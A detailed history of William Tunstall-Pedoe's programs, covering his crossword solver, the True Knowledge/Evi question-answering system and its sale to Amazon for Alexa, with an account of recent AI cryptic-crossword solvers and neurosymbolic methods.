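# The Origins of Unlikely AI: William Tunstall-Pedoe, True Knowledge, Evi and Alexa

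## The founder and his early language programs

Unlikely AI (also written UnlikelyAI) is a British company that combines language models with explicit rules and logic to try to build AI whose answers people can check and explain. William Tunstall-Pedoe, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, founded it in 2019. He had earlier built True Knowledge, a question-answering system that became the voice app Evi. Amazon bought it in 2012 and drew on it for its voice assistant, Alexa. He wrote his first programs well before True Knowledge, and they mostly involved wordplay. One of them solved cryptic crossword clues and explained the reasoning behind each answer, which is close to what Unlikely AI wants from AI in general.

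### Chronology

The dates of his companies and of his departure from Amazon are Tunstall-Pedoe's own, from William Tunstall-Pedoe's website, *About William*.

- 1991: Tunstall-Pedoe publishes a method for tuning a chess program, based on his Cambridge dissertation.
- 1993: His commercial chess game, Cyber Chess, appears.
- 1995: Hodder and Stoughton publish a book of anagrams from his program Anagram Genius.
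- 1996: The first version of his cryptic crossword solver comes out for Windows.
- 2003: *The Da Vinci Code* appears, with anagrams from Anagram Genius in its plot.
- 2005: He founds True Knowledge, later renamed Evi.
- 2012: Amazon buys Evi.
- 2014: Amazon launches Alexa.
- 2016: He leaves Amazon in February.
- 2019: He founds Unlikely AI.
- 2022: The company raises $20 million.
- 2024: In July he gives the press a first outline of its technical strategy.
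- 2026: He is still its chief executive.

### Rules, language models and their mistakes

Symbolic AI uses explicit facts and rules that a program can manipulate and a person can inspect. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its makers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to produce and interpret language. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, such as language models, with symbolic facts, rules or algorithms. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

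Suppose a library has a rule-based program with one rule, that a loan lasts 21 days, and one fact, that Maria borrowed a book on 3 March. The program answers "When is Maria's book due?" with 24 March, and a librarian can trace the date to the rule and the fact. If Maria types "How long can I hang on to this?" and nobody has written a pattern for that wording, the program returns nothing. A language model handles both wordings easily, but without the loan record it may answer "17 March" in the same confident tone as it would give the right date.

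A neurosymbolic design would have the language model interpret the question and the rule calculate the date. This prevents the model from making calculation errors, but if it misinterprets the question, the rule will correctly calculate the answer to a different one.

### Chess and anagrams

While still at school in Dundee, Tunstall-Pedoe wrote commercial software for a small business that his teacher ran. He then took a computer science degree at Cambridge, which he describes in the Royal Society's *Case study* as the university's first three-year degree in the subject. His dissertation was about ACPP (Advanced Chess Playing Program), which he used to study genetic algorithms.

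A chess program of this kind scores a position by adding up its features, such as the pieces left on the board and how well they are placed, each multiplied by a numerical weight. A genetic algorithm can choose these weights by crudely imitating evolution. It tests many random sets of weights, then combines and alters the best ones to make new sets. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *ACPP* page, Tunstall-Pedoe began with a population of 50 programs, each with its weights strung together as a "chromosome".

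The test favoured programs that chose the same moves as grandmasters. A single move changes most positional features at once, but it changes the count of pieces only if it captures something, so the test was less useful for judging what a piece is worth. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the 1991 paper also left open whether a program tuned to imitate grandmasters would play the best chess.

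He wrote Cyber Chess from scratch in 1992 and 1993, and The Fourth Dimension published it. Later accounts say the commercial game also used genetically tuned weights, but the documented experiment used ACPP.

Anagram Genius is older than either chess program. Tunstall-Pedoe began it in 1988 for British Acorn computers and later moved it to Windows, and its ninth version came out in 2003. A computer can easily rearrange letters, but it is hard to pick, from an enormous number of rearrangements, the few that read as English and comment on their subject. Anagram Genius' *Introduction to anagrams* gives the example of "The best things in life are free", which becomes "Nail-biting refreshes the feet!" Users could slant the results towards flattery or rudeness. In *Anagrams*, Tunstall-Pedoe puts the number of direct users at about five million, counting trial downloads and online use, and names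 David Bowie and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among them.

The most famous customer was the novelist Dan Brown. Tunstall-Pedoe (2006), in *My contribution to The Da Vinci Code*, recalls that Brown emailed him in September 2002 to say that he had just finished a novel using anagrams the software had found. Brown planned to thank "William Tunstall-Pedoe and his Anagram Genius software" in the acknowledgements. By the galley proofs of February 2003, the publisher had cut the software's name because, according to Tunstall-Pedoe, any mention of anagrams might give away the first big plot twist. Tunstall-Pedoe's own name remains in the published acknowledgements. He adds that this may be the first time AI software contributed to a novel. That description is generous, since the tool supplied only a handful of phrases, though they did matter to the plot.

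### The crossword solver

A cryptic clue describes its answer in two ways. One part, at the beginning or end, is a definition. The rest is wordplay, which gives disguised instructions for building the answer out of letters. The clue does not mark where the two parts divide, and its apparent meaning is intended to mislead. *Cryptonite* (Efrat et al., 2021) adds that a clue has only one possible answer, even without the letters of the surrounding grid.

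William Tunstall-Pedoe's website works through this example:

"It's indecent to let little Albert roam around inside (6)"

The six in brackets is the length of the answer. On the surface, the clue is a complaint about a child. The solver breaks the clue down as follows, with "to let" only joining the two halves.

| Words in the clue | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It's indecent | definition | a six-letter word for "indecent" |
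| little Albert | short form of the name | AL |
| roam | letters to use as they stand | ROAM |
| around | signal for an anagram | MORA |
| inside | signal to insert one group of letters in another | A + MORA + L = AMORAL |

The program prints this reasoning in plain English. Its explanation opens with "The answer is almost certainly amoral", identifies the definition and the wordplay, explains the role of each word in turn, and finishes with "'mora' placed inside 'al' is 'amoral'". A person who doubts the answer can check the explanation line by line for a mistake.

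The program can also check its answer, because the definition and the wordplay lead to it independently. A thesaurus connects "indecent" with "amoral", while the letter operations produce AMORAL from "Albert" and "roaming" without using the meaning of "indecent". The two are unlikely to agree by coincidence. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that 30 of the 15,000 six-letter words in English could mean "indecent". A mistaken reading of the wordplay that happened to spell a real word would then match the definition about once in 500 tries.

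But a solver tries many readings of a clue. This one has nine words, so it can be split in eight places, and the definition may be on either side of the split. That gives sixteen readings before the program has decided the role of any individual word, and "around" can signal a reversal as well as an anagram. Trying more readings produces more false matches, so "almost certainly" is the right strength of claim.

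Solvers of ordinary crosswords have no such check. A clue like "Boy's name" has dozens of equally good answers, and a solver can choose between them only by using the crossing words. Proverb, a program written by Michael Littman, Greg Keim and Noam Shazeer to solve American puzzles, therefore relied on a large database of old clues and a method for fitting candidate answers into the grid. American grids help because every letter belongs to two words, while in British cryptic grids only about half do.

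Littman reviewed the cryptic solver in a 2001 survey of programs that play language games. He called it "one of the most sophisticated language-game-playing programs that has been written", citing its combination of a detailed lexicon, puzzle-specific knowledge, search and natural-language explanations. Littman had worked on the problem himself, which makes his praise more credible, although he also thanked Tunstall-Pedoe for help with the paper. His praise is for the program's design and does not show how many clues it solved correctly.

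The evidence for how well the solver works comes mainly from Tunstall-Pedoe himself. He writes on his website that he expected it to solve a small minority of clues, and that the latest version solves "a significant majority" of those in a serious newspaper such as *The Daily Telegraph*, but he gives no percentage or test set. In 1998 he set up Genius 2000 Software, which sold the Windows solver as Crossword Maestro. Crossword Maestro's successor is the phone app Crossword Genius, which became Unlikely AI's first product.

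Siddhartha Chatterjee, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, built a rival system. In *Darmok*, Chatterjee (2026) credits Crossword Maestro and an earlier program, LACROSS, with showing that word lists and hand-written grammar rules could take apart single-step clues. The newer version, at least, goes beyond single-step clues, since the AMORAL clue puts an anagram inside an insertion. Chatterjee also writes that no automated system before his own had approached championship standard on full grids against the clock. If he is right, Crossword Genius had not come close to that standard either, and the website is out of date in saying that Tunstall-Pedoe is the only person to have programmed a computer to solve cryptic clues.

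### Cryptic solving by AI since 2021

Language models were poor at this at first. Efrat and colleagues trained one on several hundred thousand clues from *The Times* and *The Telegraph*, and it solved 7.6% of the test clues. Andrews and Witteveen (2025), in *A Reasoning-Based Approach to Cryptic Crossword Clue Solving*, set a new record on the same collection with a neurosymbolic design. A language model proposes answers, a further step proposes wordplay to justify each one, and a verifier checks the justification, written as a short Python program. Readers can inspect a proof that passes, much as they can the printed explanation for AMORAL.

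Chatterjee audited the published code and measured how much the verifier contributed. The code samples 20 candidate answers for each clue and tries up to three times to prove each one. On 200 validation clues, picking the answer with the most proofs solved 14%, while ignoring the proofs and picking the answer the model proposed most often solved 28%. The full system, which uses frequency when no proof succeeds, also solved 28%. On a separate set of 200 test clues, however, adding the verifier raised the score from 25.5% to 32.5%, or fourteen more clues.

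One of Chatterjee's trials shows how such a check can go wrong. The clue was "Soldiers occupy a position around river (4)", and the answer was EBRO. A newer model, given the wrong river ERNE to prove, reversed RE (Royal Engineers) to get ER and added NE for "a position". The verifier rejected "position" as a meaning of NE, but its error message listed "north-east" among the permitted ones. The model then cited "North-East", a phrase that appears nowhere in the clue, and the abbreviation check passed. A formatting check eventually stopped the proof. Chatterjee tried only five pairs of clue and answer this way, and all five, including both correct answers, failed because of the formatting check or some other fault, so the evidence is anecdotal. The example still shows a weakness in the verifier. Code can determine whether the letters fit together, but to decide whether a word in the clue means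 what the proof takes it to mean, the verifier depended on the model it was supposed to check.

Chatterjee gave up on proofs and built Darmok around agreement. It gives each clue to three language models and accepts an answer if the main model or any two models propose it, or if one model proposes it and a word already in the grid supports it. It can reject an answer that contradicts crossing words. The 2025 version entered that year's *Times* Crossword Championship. PuzzCulture's *Darmok* (2026) recounts that it solved two of the three semi-final puzzles but gave up on the last with one clue unsolved. On 10 October 2026 its successor solved all 210 clues of the championship and was faster than every human competitor in every round. It finished the final in 6 minutes 52 seconds, while Liam Hughes, the human champion, took 10 minutes 5 seconds.

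Three of the five human finalists got the same clue wrong, "Wolf trap missing its lowest crosspiece? (5)". The crossing letters allow both SCARF and SNARF, and either can mean to wolf food. The wordplay shows that the answer is SNARF, because removing the bottom bar from the E in SNARE leaves an F.

By then a language model could solve cryptic crosswords without Darmok's machinery. Chatterjee gave single models whole championship puzzles in one prompt. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved all seven without error in each of three runs, in a median of 4 minutes 32 seconds. In July, Hawking (2026) had tried consumer chatbots on a hard puzzle in *I Gave the Hardest Cryptic Crossword I Could Find* and reported that humans were well ahead. The result of his informal test no longer holds for the best systems. Of two models released that same month, Claude Fable 5 completed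 19 of its 21 runs perfectly and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 16 of 21. Most of their failures were refusals or timeouts.

Explicit constraints still helped inside Darmok. On a test set of 463 clues, it got 13 fewer answers right without the retries that use crossing letters. No other single removal made a difference beyond chance. Accuracy was also higher when the prompt required an explanation of the wordplay. Of the answers that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro returned, 98.5% were right with that prompt, compared with 90.1% when a stripped-down prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence score. The model also ran out of time more often when it had to explain the wordplay, apparently because it kept searching when it would otherwise have guessed.

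However, a model's answer may not follow from its explanation. On one semi-final clue, Gemini 4 Argon, a newer Google model, correctly found the base word CONTEST and the instruction to change S to X, but it then answered CONTEST in two separate runs. A program that applied the substitution as a rule would have printed CONTEXT.

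## How True Knowledge answered questions

Tunstall-Pedoe began True Knowledge as a personal project in the late 1990s, soon after the first version of his crossword solver. He meant the new system to answer questions on any subject. *True Knowledge* (Tunstall-Pedoe, 2010), an article in *AI Magazine*, describes its aim as the "holy grail" of internet search, which was to give direct answers to questions in ordinary English instead of lists of links. The article appeared in a special issue on question answering. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Question Answering* (Gunning, Chaudhri and Welty, 2010) presents the issue's six articles as covering some of the most interesting systems then in development, including IBM's Watson.

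The main ideas date from 2000 at the latest. Tunstall-Pedoe (2010) criticises keyword search and ordinary databases in *Knowledge storage and retrieval system and method*, a US patent that goes back to a provisional application of November 2000. A keyword search for "Bill Clinton" misses pages that call him "President Clinton", and a search for the board game Go also returns pages that use the word in other ways. A database table may have a column headed "annual salary", but the software cannot give anyone's monthly pay until a programmer writes code to divide the figure by twelve.

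Tunstall-Pedoe's remedy was to store knowledge of every kind in one simple format and reason over it with general methods. The work became full-time in late 2005, according to his lecture slides, *Make it Brilliant and They Will Come* (Tunstall-Pedoe, 2015). In 2006 he transferred the intellectual property to a new company, True Knowledge Ltd. By 2010 it had 30 employees, and its website was answering millions of questions a month.

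### Facts, classes and generators

The core of the system was a knowledge base, a store of structured facts that a program can search and reason over. A fact was a named relation between two named entities, such as [london] [is located in] [the uk]. The square brackets mark identifiers, which read like English for convenience, though numbers would have worked just as well.

Each fact also had a name, so one fact could be about another. The system used this to record when facts were true. For example, fact 1 might be that Barack Obama is the president of the United States, and fact 2 might give the period in which fact 1 holds. When a new president takes office, that period ends, but fact 1 stays in the knowledge base, so the system can still use it to answer questions about 2010. Facts could also be negative, stating that a relation does not hold between two entities.

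Tunstall-Pedoe divides the contents into three kinds, each about a third of the total. Commonsense knowledge is what everybody already knows, for example that London is a place. Factual knowledge is what people might want to look up, such as the age of Big Ben. Lexical knowledge connects words to entities, for example by recording that "the uk" can denote the United Kingdom.

In February 2010 the knowledge base held 240 million facts about 8 million entities, an average of 30 per entity. Tunstall-Pedoe classed only about ten of those as things a user might want to find out. Most of the rest helped the program interpret questions and draw inferences.

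Much of the commonsense knowledge was in the ontology, a tree of classes that defined what kind of thing each entity was. The root class was [object], and classes further down were as specific as [tilt bridge] and [malaysian federal road]. The main part had more than 20,000 classes, not counting species and products. The company built it by hand because no existing ontology was broad and precise enough. Tunstall-Pedoe concedes that this may conflict with his principle that the system should scale, but he argues that the job was limited. By 2010 the company was adding new classes more slowly, and the vast majority of new entities fit an existing class.

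A generator was True Knowledge's name for an inference rule that produces new facts from stored ones. Suppose the knowledge base contains these two facts:

- [big ben] [is located in] [london]
- [london] [is located in] [the uk]

The system could generate the fact that Big Ben is in the UK from facts it already had when a question required it, so nobody had to store it. It had about 1,500 generators, or rules for producing new facts, which Tunstall-Pedoe designed to be as general as possible. One applied to every symmetric relation. Given that Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama, it produced the fact that Michelle Obama is married to Barack Obama, for the same period of time. The rule did not apply to [is a parent of], because that relation is not symmetric.

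Some generators had program code attached for calculations. One worked out the day of the week for any date, so the system could answer that 3 July 1863 was a Friday.

### From question to query

Before it could use any of this, the program had to turn an English question into a formal query. It did so with about 1,200 patterns called translation templates, each covering one class of English questions. The table shows this process for "What is the capital of France?"

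| Step | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Match the wording | Finds a template for "what" or "which" followed by two unknown strings | "is the capital of" and "France" |
| Look up the strings | Runs the template's header query, which searches the lexical facts for possible meanings | The relation [is the capital of], with either [france] or [france national football team] |
| Build the candidates | Puts each pair of meanings into the template's final query | "What is now the capital of the country?" and "What is now the capital of the football team?", both in formal terms |
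| Remove impossible readings | Checks each entity against the class that the relation requires | The relation requires a [governed area], so the football team drops out |
| Run the remaining query | Searches stored and generated facts for an entity that fits at the present time | Paris |

The football team is a sensible candidate at the second step, because "France" means the team in "Who is the captain of France?" When the question is about the capital of France, a person rejects that reading without noticing. The program needed an explicit fact about what kind of thing can have a capital, and a chain of class facts to show that a football team is not that kind of thing.

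The template itself contains nothing about capitals or countries, so it also handles questions that ask for the "age" of the Golden Gate Bridge or the local time in Chicago. Tunstall-Pedoe intended staff to cover new subjects this way, normally by adding facts, including lexical ones, without changing the program code. The system worked only in English, but a French version could have used the existing factual knowledge and would mostly have needed new templates and lexical facts.

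Class knowledge cannot settle every ambiguity. "Is Georgia a country?" still has two readings, because the US state and the country are both places. The program could answer for both, saying no for the state and yes for the country. It could also ask the user which one they meant, or choose the more likely reading and offer the other as an alternative.

### Explanations and consistency checks

The program could record each step it took to reach an answer and turn the record into a detailed explanation. It could also print only the stored facts it had used, which for Big Ben and the UK would be the two location facts listed above. Tunstall-Pedoe found that these facts were usually enough, because users could easily make the inference themselves.

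Tunstall-Pedoe wanted the program to explain its answers because people have to take responsibility for decisions they base on an answer, and so need to be able to justify it to others. He writes in the patent that a "black box" that prints an answer without an explanation is less useful in many situations. According to the patent, the program could answer "no" only by proving that an opposite relation held during an overlapping period. Failing to find a fact was not enough, since the knowledge base might be incomplete.

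True Knowledge used the same reasoning to check new facts, a process Tunstall-Pedoe calls system assessment. Suppose someone submits the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The knowledge base already contains his birthplace, Hawaii, and the rule that a person has only one place of birth. The program can infer that Chicago and Hawaii are separate places, so it rejects the claim as contradicting existing facts.

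This check detects conflicts but cannot establish which claim is true. If the Chicago claim had arrived first, the same steps would have rejected Hawaii. In *True Knowledge*, a February 2008 blog review of the test version, Simmons describes a real case in which the order mattered. He asked who the author of *Jurassic Park* was, and the program replied "I don't know" and offered to let him add the missing entry. He entered *Jurassic Park* as a film and then added Michael Crichton as its author. The program then answered his question and showed how it had reached the answer. But Crichton wrote the novel, and the entry described the 1993 film.

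When Simmons tried to add that *Jurassic Park* is a book, the program refused because it already listed *Jurassic Park* as a film, and a film cannot be a book. The refusal was logically correct; the novel needed a separate entry. The program had earlier accepted the doubtful fact that the film had an author, because its class rules allowed this. The explanation at least made the mistake visible, and Simmons remarked that it felt odd to call anyone the author of a film.

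The system also relied on users to correct such mistakes. They could endorse or contradict a fact and cite sources, and enough contradictions could lead the system to reject it even if it conflicted with no others. The system kept rejected facts but marked them "believed untrue" and did not use them in answers. If the older fact in a conflict later turned out to be false, the system automatically restored the newer one.

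### Where the facts came from

A large share of the staff either added knowledge directly or built tools to add it in bulk. They imported databases, including Freebase, a free online store of structured facts. A program also collected facts from Wikipedia, mainly from its summary boxes and categories, and updated them as the pages changed.

Members of the public supplied less than one fact in a thousand, or fewer than 240,000 of the 2010 total, yet more than 10% of the questions the system answered used at least one of these facts. Much of this is probably due to how the site collected them. If the program could interpret a question but lacked the answer, it could prompt the user to add the missing fact, as it did when someone asked for the height of the actress Adrianne Palicki. At least one person had wanted to know each fact gathered this way, whereas a bulk import includes many facts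 that nobody will ever ask about.

The newest source was ordinary text on the web. The program broke sentences down into simple statements, translated them into facts with the same technology it used for questions, and checked the results against the knowledge base. In Tunstall-Pedoe's example, the sentence "David Letterman is also a television and film producer" produced two statements, that Letterman is a television and that he is a film producer. The program could infer that no person is a television, so it kept only the second.

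He reports that 98% of the facts extracted in this way were accurate without any human checking, but he does not say how many facts he sampled or who judged them. The program achieved this by being selective. It could turn only a few per cent of the simplified sentences into unambiguous facts, and it accepted only a small minority of those. An inference that combines several facts is more likely to include an error. If an answer depended on three facts from this source and their errors were independent, all three would be correct about 94% of the time.

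### Comparison with Wolfram Alpha, Freebase and Cyc

Tunstall-Pedoe considers Wolfram Alpha possibly the closest system to True Knowledge, since it also answered questions from structured data and calculation. But Wolfram Alpha kept its data in many separate tables and relied on some six million lines of code, with new code for each new subject. True Knowledge stored everything in one format, and its query engine had no subject-specific code. It also tried to account for every word in a question, while Wolfram Alpha mostly picked out the main words.

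Wolfram Alpha's staff checked all data before adding it and hired specialists before starting on a new subject. True Knowledge added much of its material unchecked and relied on system and user assessment to find mistakes. This cost less but let through errors like the *Jurassic Park* one.

Freebase had plenty of structured facts but no inference system and no way to answer questions in ordinary English. It also sorted its topics into broad categories instead of a full ontology.

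Cyc, an AI project that began in 1984, had more in common with True Knowledge, including an ontology, commonsense knowledge and inference. Cyc's formal language could express more, such as statements about what is possible or necessary. True Knowledge's facts were much simpler. In the patent, Tunstall-Pedoe argues that this simplicity lets the facts fit into an ordinary four-column database table, where a program can look them up quickly.

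Cyc also divided its knowledge into "microtheories", each covering one area, and required consistency only within each one. True Knowledge tried to keep all its knowledge consistent. This let the program test a new fact against everything it had stored, but left no obvious place for fiction, where people and places have properties that contradict the real world. This may be why the site, as Simmons reports, asked users not to enter fictional things such as unicorns.

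### How many questions it could answer

Tunstall-Pedoe measured how often his own system could answer questions, and the results varied greatly with the source of the questions. On True Knowledge's website, it answered "much more than half" of what people typed. Some of these users knew what the system could do and had presumably learned to avoid questions that failed.

Questions from discussion forums were far harder. The system answered about 2% of those from the worst sources and close to 10% from the best. People on forums write for other people, so they spell carelessly and leave out context that a human reader can guess. Many of them have also tried a search engine first, which removes the easy questions.

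Tunstall-Pedoe wanted a fairer measure than either, so he defined a hypothetical benchmark of "answerable life questions". It would contain all the questions English speakers would ask if they posed a clearly worded question every time they needed information, except any that a well-equipped person could not answer from online sources with reasonable effort. No such collection existed, so he approximated it with "a mixture of sources and some guesswork". True Knowledge answered about 17% of the questions in this approximation.

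He then sampled the failures to see what was missing. New facts alone would have raised the score by about 36 percentage points, and new templates or generators by roughly 20 more. Answering the remaining 27% or so required either extending the technology or having a person write the answers in advance. One of his examples is "How do I remove the battery from my iPhone?", which asks for instructions that do not fit easily into relations between pairs of entities.

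These figures are rough, because the article does not give the number of questions in the benchmark or the number of correct answers, and the 36 and 20 points are estimates of what further work might achieve. Still, a founder promoting his product had little reason to understate its coverage, so 17% is unlikely to be far too low.

*Evaluación del rendimiento de los sistemas de búsqueda de respuestas* (Olvera-Lobo and Gutiérrez-Artacho, 2013), an independent study, compared the correctness of answers from True Knowledge and three other systems to 500 questions from two international evaluation programmes. Students at the University of Granada judged the answers in groups of three. They marked 67.4% of True Knowledge's 766 answers as correct and 13.2% as wrong. The other 19.5% contained the right information along with irrelevant material.

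START, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did better, with 84.3% correct. The gap was smaller for the first answer listed, which was correct for 83% of questions with True Knowledge and 89% with START. However, Olvera-Lobo and Gutiérrez-Artacho used only questions that all four systems had answered, out of a pool of 1,980. Their results are therefore of little use for estimating how often True Knowledge gave no answer, which was the more common problem according to Tunstall-Pedoe's own figures.

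In a narrow field, the company could solve that problem by loading enough data. For example, it added details of about 325,000 British retail businesses so that the system could answer questions about where to buy a product in a given town. Everyday questions aren't limited to one field. The knowledge base had grown from a few hundred facts in the first prototype to 240 million, but more than a third of the benchmark questions still failed only because facts were missing. Tunstall-Pedoe hoped to make the knowledge base several orders of magnitude larger. Even then, someone would have had to anticipate how people phrase their questions. If no template matched the wording, the program could not answer the question, whether or not it had the facts.

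## From True Knowledge to Evi, Amazon and Alexa

By 2010 True Knowledge could answer roughly one everyday question in six, but it had not found a way to make money from this. In his 2015 Cambridge lecture, Tunstall-Pedoe counts four attempts to build a business, all with the same technology and aim. The first three failed, and the fourth, a phone app called Evi, led to the sale to Amazon.

### The early money

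The company started in 2006 with three people, a government grant of £75,000 and £45,000 from friends and family. The money paid for a year of work and what Tunstall-Pedoe calls a crude demo. Angel investors added £650,000 in 2007. In 2008 Octopus Ventures, a London firm, led the first venture capital round of £2 million.

According to press reports, Octopus first invested a year earlier. ArnoldIT (2009), a site about search technology, lists $1.2 million from Octopus in 2007 and a second round of $4 million in mid-2008. Ali, in *Online Search Firm True Knowledge Gets Second Round Funding*, also calls Octopus an existing investor at the time of the 2008 round.

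The two versions agree if Octopus's first investment was part of what Tunstall-Pedoe calls the angel round. A pound was worth about two dollars, so £650,000 was about $1.3 million. Browser Media's *UK search engine True Knowledge receives funding* gives the total raised by 2008 as $5.4 million, or £2.8 million. The sums in the slides already add up to £2.77 million, so a separate Octopus investment in 2007 would make the total too high. More rounds followed, but the company never disclosed the full amount.

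### A website, a licence and free traffic from Google

The first product, from about 2006, was a website where people could ask questions and add facts. When the system had no answer, the site showed ordinary web results. The site put a tiny company in direct competition with Google. VentureBeat tried the site in 2008 and found that it had plenty of data on cities and famous people, but also many gaps and some trouble understanding queries.

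Tunstall-Pedoe calls the site a great technology demo that never caught on with consumers. He blames the competition and also the site's design, because the company had little expertise in products or user experience. People rarely tell founders what they are doing badly, he says, just as they do not tell proud parents that their baby is ugly. He did not learn this lesson until 2011.

From about 2008 the company tried to license its technology to large search engines such as Google, Bing and Yahoo. Under the proposal, they would show True Knowledge's answer, whenever it had one, in a box above the usual links. The search companies were interested, but none signed a deal. Tunstall-Pedoe blames their preference for technology they had built themselves and the delay before True Knowledge's answers arrived. In Business Insider's *William Tunstall-Pedoe*, a 2016 profile, he admits that his original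 program "took many seconds to do stuff", though his engineers later made it far faster.

Google, at least, was willing to buy structured knowledge from outside. It acquired the company behind Freebase in 2010 and built its Knowledge Graph from there, according to *Machine Knowledge*, a survey of large knowledge bases (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2020). Google could add Freebase's facts to its own search software, while True Knowledge offered a complete system that would have had to respond as fast as a Google search. True Knowledge did make some smaller deals with developers who used its answers in their own products.

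In June 2009 the company tried a third approach, which needed no deal with a search engine. It created web addresses that each contained a question. Opening one sent the question to the system and displayed the answer, so the site could have a page for any question. The company pointed Google to the pages for millions of questions that people were likely to search for, and Google indexed them and sent visitors for free.

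Traffic grew by more than 10% a week for a long time. It reached 3.8 million in September 2010, 4.4 million in October and 5.2 million in November. The slides do not show whether these figures are visits or visitors, but True Knowledge reported more than three million users in a press release. Growth had slowed to just under 4% a week by that autumn, though the site still set a new traffic record 19 weeks in a row, until Thanksgiving. In January 2011 an older service, also called Alexa, ranked the site 4,403rd in the world for web traffic, ahead of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's.

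Links from other websites help a page rise in Google's results, so the company also wanted press coverage. In November 2010 it announced that it had calculated the most boring day since 1900, which was 11 April 1954. The announcement was a great success as publicity. Tunstall-Pedoe counts thousands of press mentions, and journalists were still returning to the story every April when he gave his lecture. The result means little as history, because the program could only use events in its knowledge base, so a day could seem boring because its sources recorded little about it.

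None of this made the company profitable. Silicon Valley investors had lost interest in businesses that depended on search traffic, and the company's attempt to raise money failed. In February 2011 Google released Panda, a change to its ranking system that demoted sites it judged low-quality, and True Knowledge lost half its traffic.

### The Evi app

In early 2011 the company risked its future on building its own phone app, Evi. It had a first version by June, four months before Apple launched Siri on the iPhone 4S, so Evi did not start as a copy of Siri. Evi came out for iPhone and Android on 23 January 2012.

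Evi turned the user's speech into text with software licensed from Nuance, an American company that also supplied Apple. True Knowledge's own system then interpreted the text. The app also used outside services such as Yelp for local information.

MacRumors (2012) compared Evi with Siri on a question about who was US president when Queen Elizabeth II was young. Siri suggested a web search. Evi used the dates in its knowledge base to work out when the Queen was a teenager, compared those years with the presidents' terms and named the two men who were in office then.

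So many people tried the app that they overloaded its servers, and the company apologised. Gulf News' *Meet Evi, Britain's answer to Apple's all-knowing Siri* reported that Evi was still approaching half a million downloads after three weeks. The article puts the knowledge base at 635 million facts, more than twice its size in late 2010.

On 24 February an Apple representative phoned True Knowledge to say Apple would remove Evi from its App Store. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific's *Apple to pull Siri-like 'Evi'* (2012) cites a rule against apps that were "confusingly similar" to Apple's products. Apple had approved Evi only a month earlier, when Siri was already on sale.

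True Knowledge told the press about the call. Within days, reports emerged that Apple would let the app stay if the developers made it look less like Siri. The Register's *Apple tells Siri rival Evi* (2012) notes that Evi could find British businesses, which Siri could not yet do. When neither company replied to its questions, The Register asked Evi whether Apple would remove it, and the app replied, "Good question. Not sure what the answer is though."

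Evi stayed in the store and passed a million installations about four months after its launch. The company announced this in Cambridge Network's *New name for True Knowledge as company expands*, along with its new name, Evi. It also appointed a new chief executive, Barak Berkowitz, who had been managing director of Wolfram Alpha. Tunstall-Pedoe became chief product officer.

### The sale to Amazon

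Tunstall-Pedoe says there were 40 serious approaches from large companies after Evi's launch. He told Business Insider that two companies besides Amazon offered to buy the business, and that investors were willing to fund it if it stayed independent. One of the other bidders would have moved it to the San Francisco Bay Area and cut half the team, while Amazon wanted to keep the team in Cambridge and expand it.

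The sale closed in October 2012, when Evi had about 30 staff. Amazon was so secretive that Tunstall-Pedoe did not learn the full plan for its new product until afterwards.

The sale became public on 17 April 2013, which is why some accounts date it to that year. The technology site TechCrunch broke the news and, citing unnamed sources, gave the price as $26 million. According to MacRumors' *Amazon Acquires Siri-Challenger 'Evi' for $26 Million?* (2013), Amazon and Evi's founders did not respond, and Octopus declined to comment. Other outlets repeated TechCrunch's figure, so their reports do not confirm it independently. Gizmodo's *Amazon Has Acquired a Siri-Like App Company* correctly dated the purchase to late 2012.

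At Amazon, Tunstall-Pedoe joined a project to build a speaker that people could talk to from across the room. Many people had assumed that Amazon wanted Evi for a smartphone, which the company was also developing. Analysts who spoke to Digital Commerce 360 (2013) also suggested that Amazon wanted to make the Kindle smarter or simply to hire Evi's developers.

### How much of Alexa came from Evi

That speaker became the Amazon Echo, and its assistant became Alexa. Tunstall-Pedoe told the Royal Society that Evi developed "much of the artificial intelligence technology behind Amazon Alexa". Business Insider's headline credits him with teaching Alexa to talk. AI Magazine (2022), a trade magazine unrelated to the journal that published his 2010 article, describes Alexa as "largely based" on Ivona, a Polish speech synthesiser. Evi and Ivona supplied different parts of Alexa.

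The idea for the product came from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to the journalist Brad Stone's book *Amazon Unbound*. In January 2011 Bezos emailed colleagues to propose "a $20 device with its brains in the cloud" that people would control entirely by voice. He soon sketched a speaker with a microphone and a mute button. The email came a year before Evi's release and almost two years before Amazon bought the company.

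Amazon got its speech technology from other companies. It bought Yap, which turned voicemails into text, for about $25 million, close to the reported price of Evi. Amazon discarded much of Yap's software but kept its speech scientists, who helped build Alexa's speech recognition. Their hardest problem was getting Alexa to recognize speech from across a room, where walls and ceilings reflect the sound and other people may be talking. Ivona provided the technology for Alexa's voice.

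To train the system, Amazon needed recordings from real homes. WBUR's *The Prime Effect* (2021) describes how the company rented houses and apartments, at first around Boston, and paid people to read scripts near hidden prototypes. By 2014 this had increased Amazon's speech data 10,000-fold.

Tunstall-Pedoe's account fits this division. His slides list speech recognition and synthesis among the things a system like Evi needs, but exclude them from its core technology. In 2016 he praised Amazon for getting the Echo to work from a distance. Evi's strengths were representing knowledge, understanding questions, reasoning and putting answers into words.

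The best evidence that Amazon used these strengths comes from Weikum and colleagues, one of whom, Xin Luna Dong, worked at Amazon. They write that Evi's knowledge graph "laid the foundation for Alexa question answering". In a job advertisement quoted by Business Insider, Amazon says that the Evi team played "a key role in the development of Alexa" and describes the team's work as understanding language, acquiring structured knowledge and machine reasoning.

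Tunstall-Pedoe's demonstration for Business Insider suggests that the reasoning survived too. He asked an Echo who was president when Barack Obama was a teenager, a question from Evi's publicity. Alexa named Reagan, Nixon, Carter and Ford. Nixon belongs on the list by only five days, because Obama turned 13 on 4 August 1974 and Nixon resigned on 9 August. Someone answering from memory could easily leave him out, but a program that compares dates would include him. Since Tunstall-Pedoe chose a question he knew Evi could answer, the test is weak evidence of how often Alexa answered other questions correctly.

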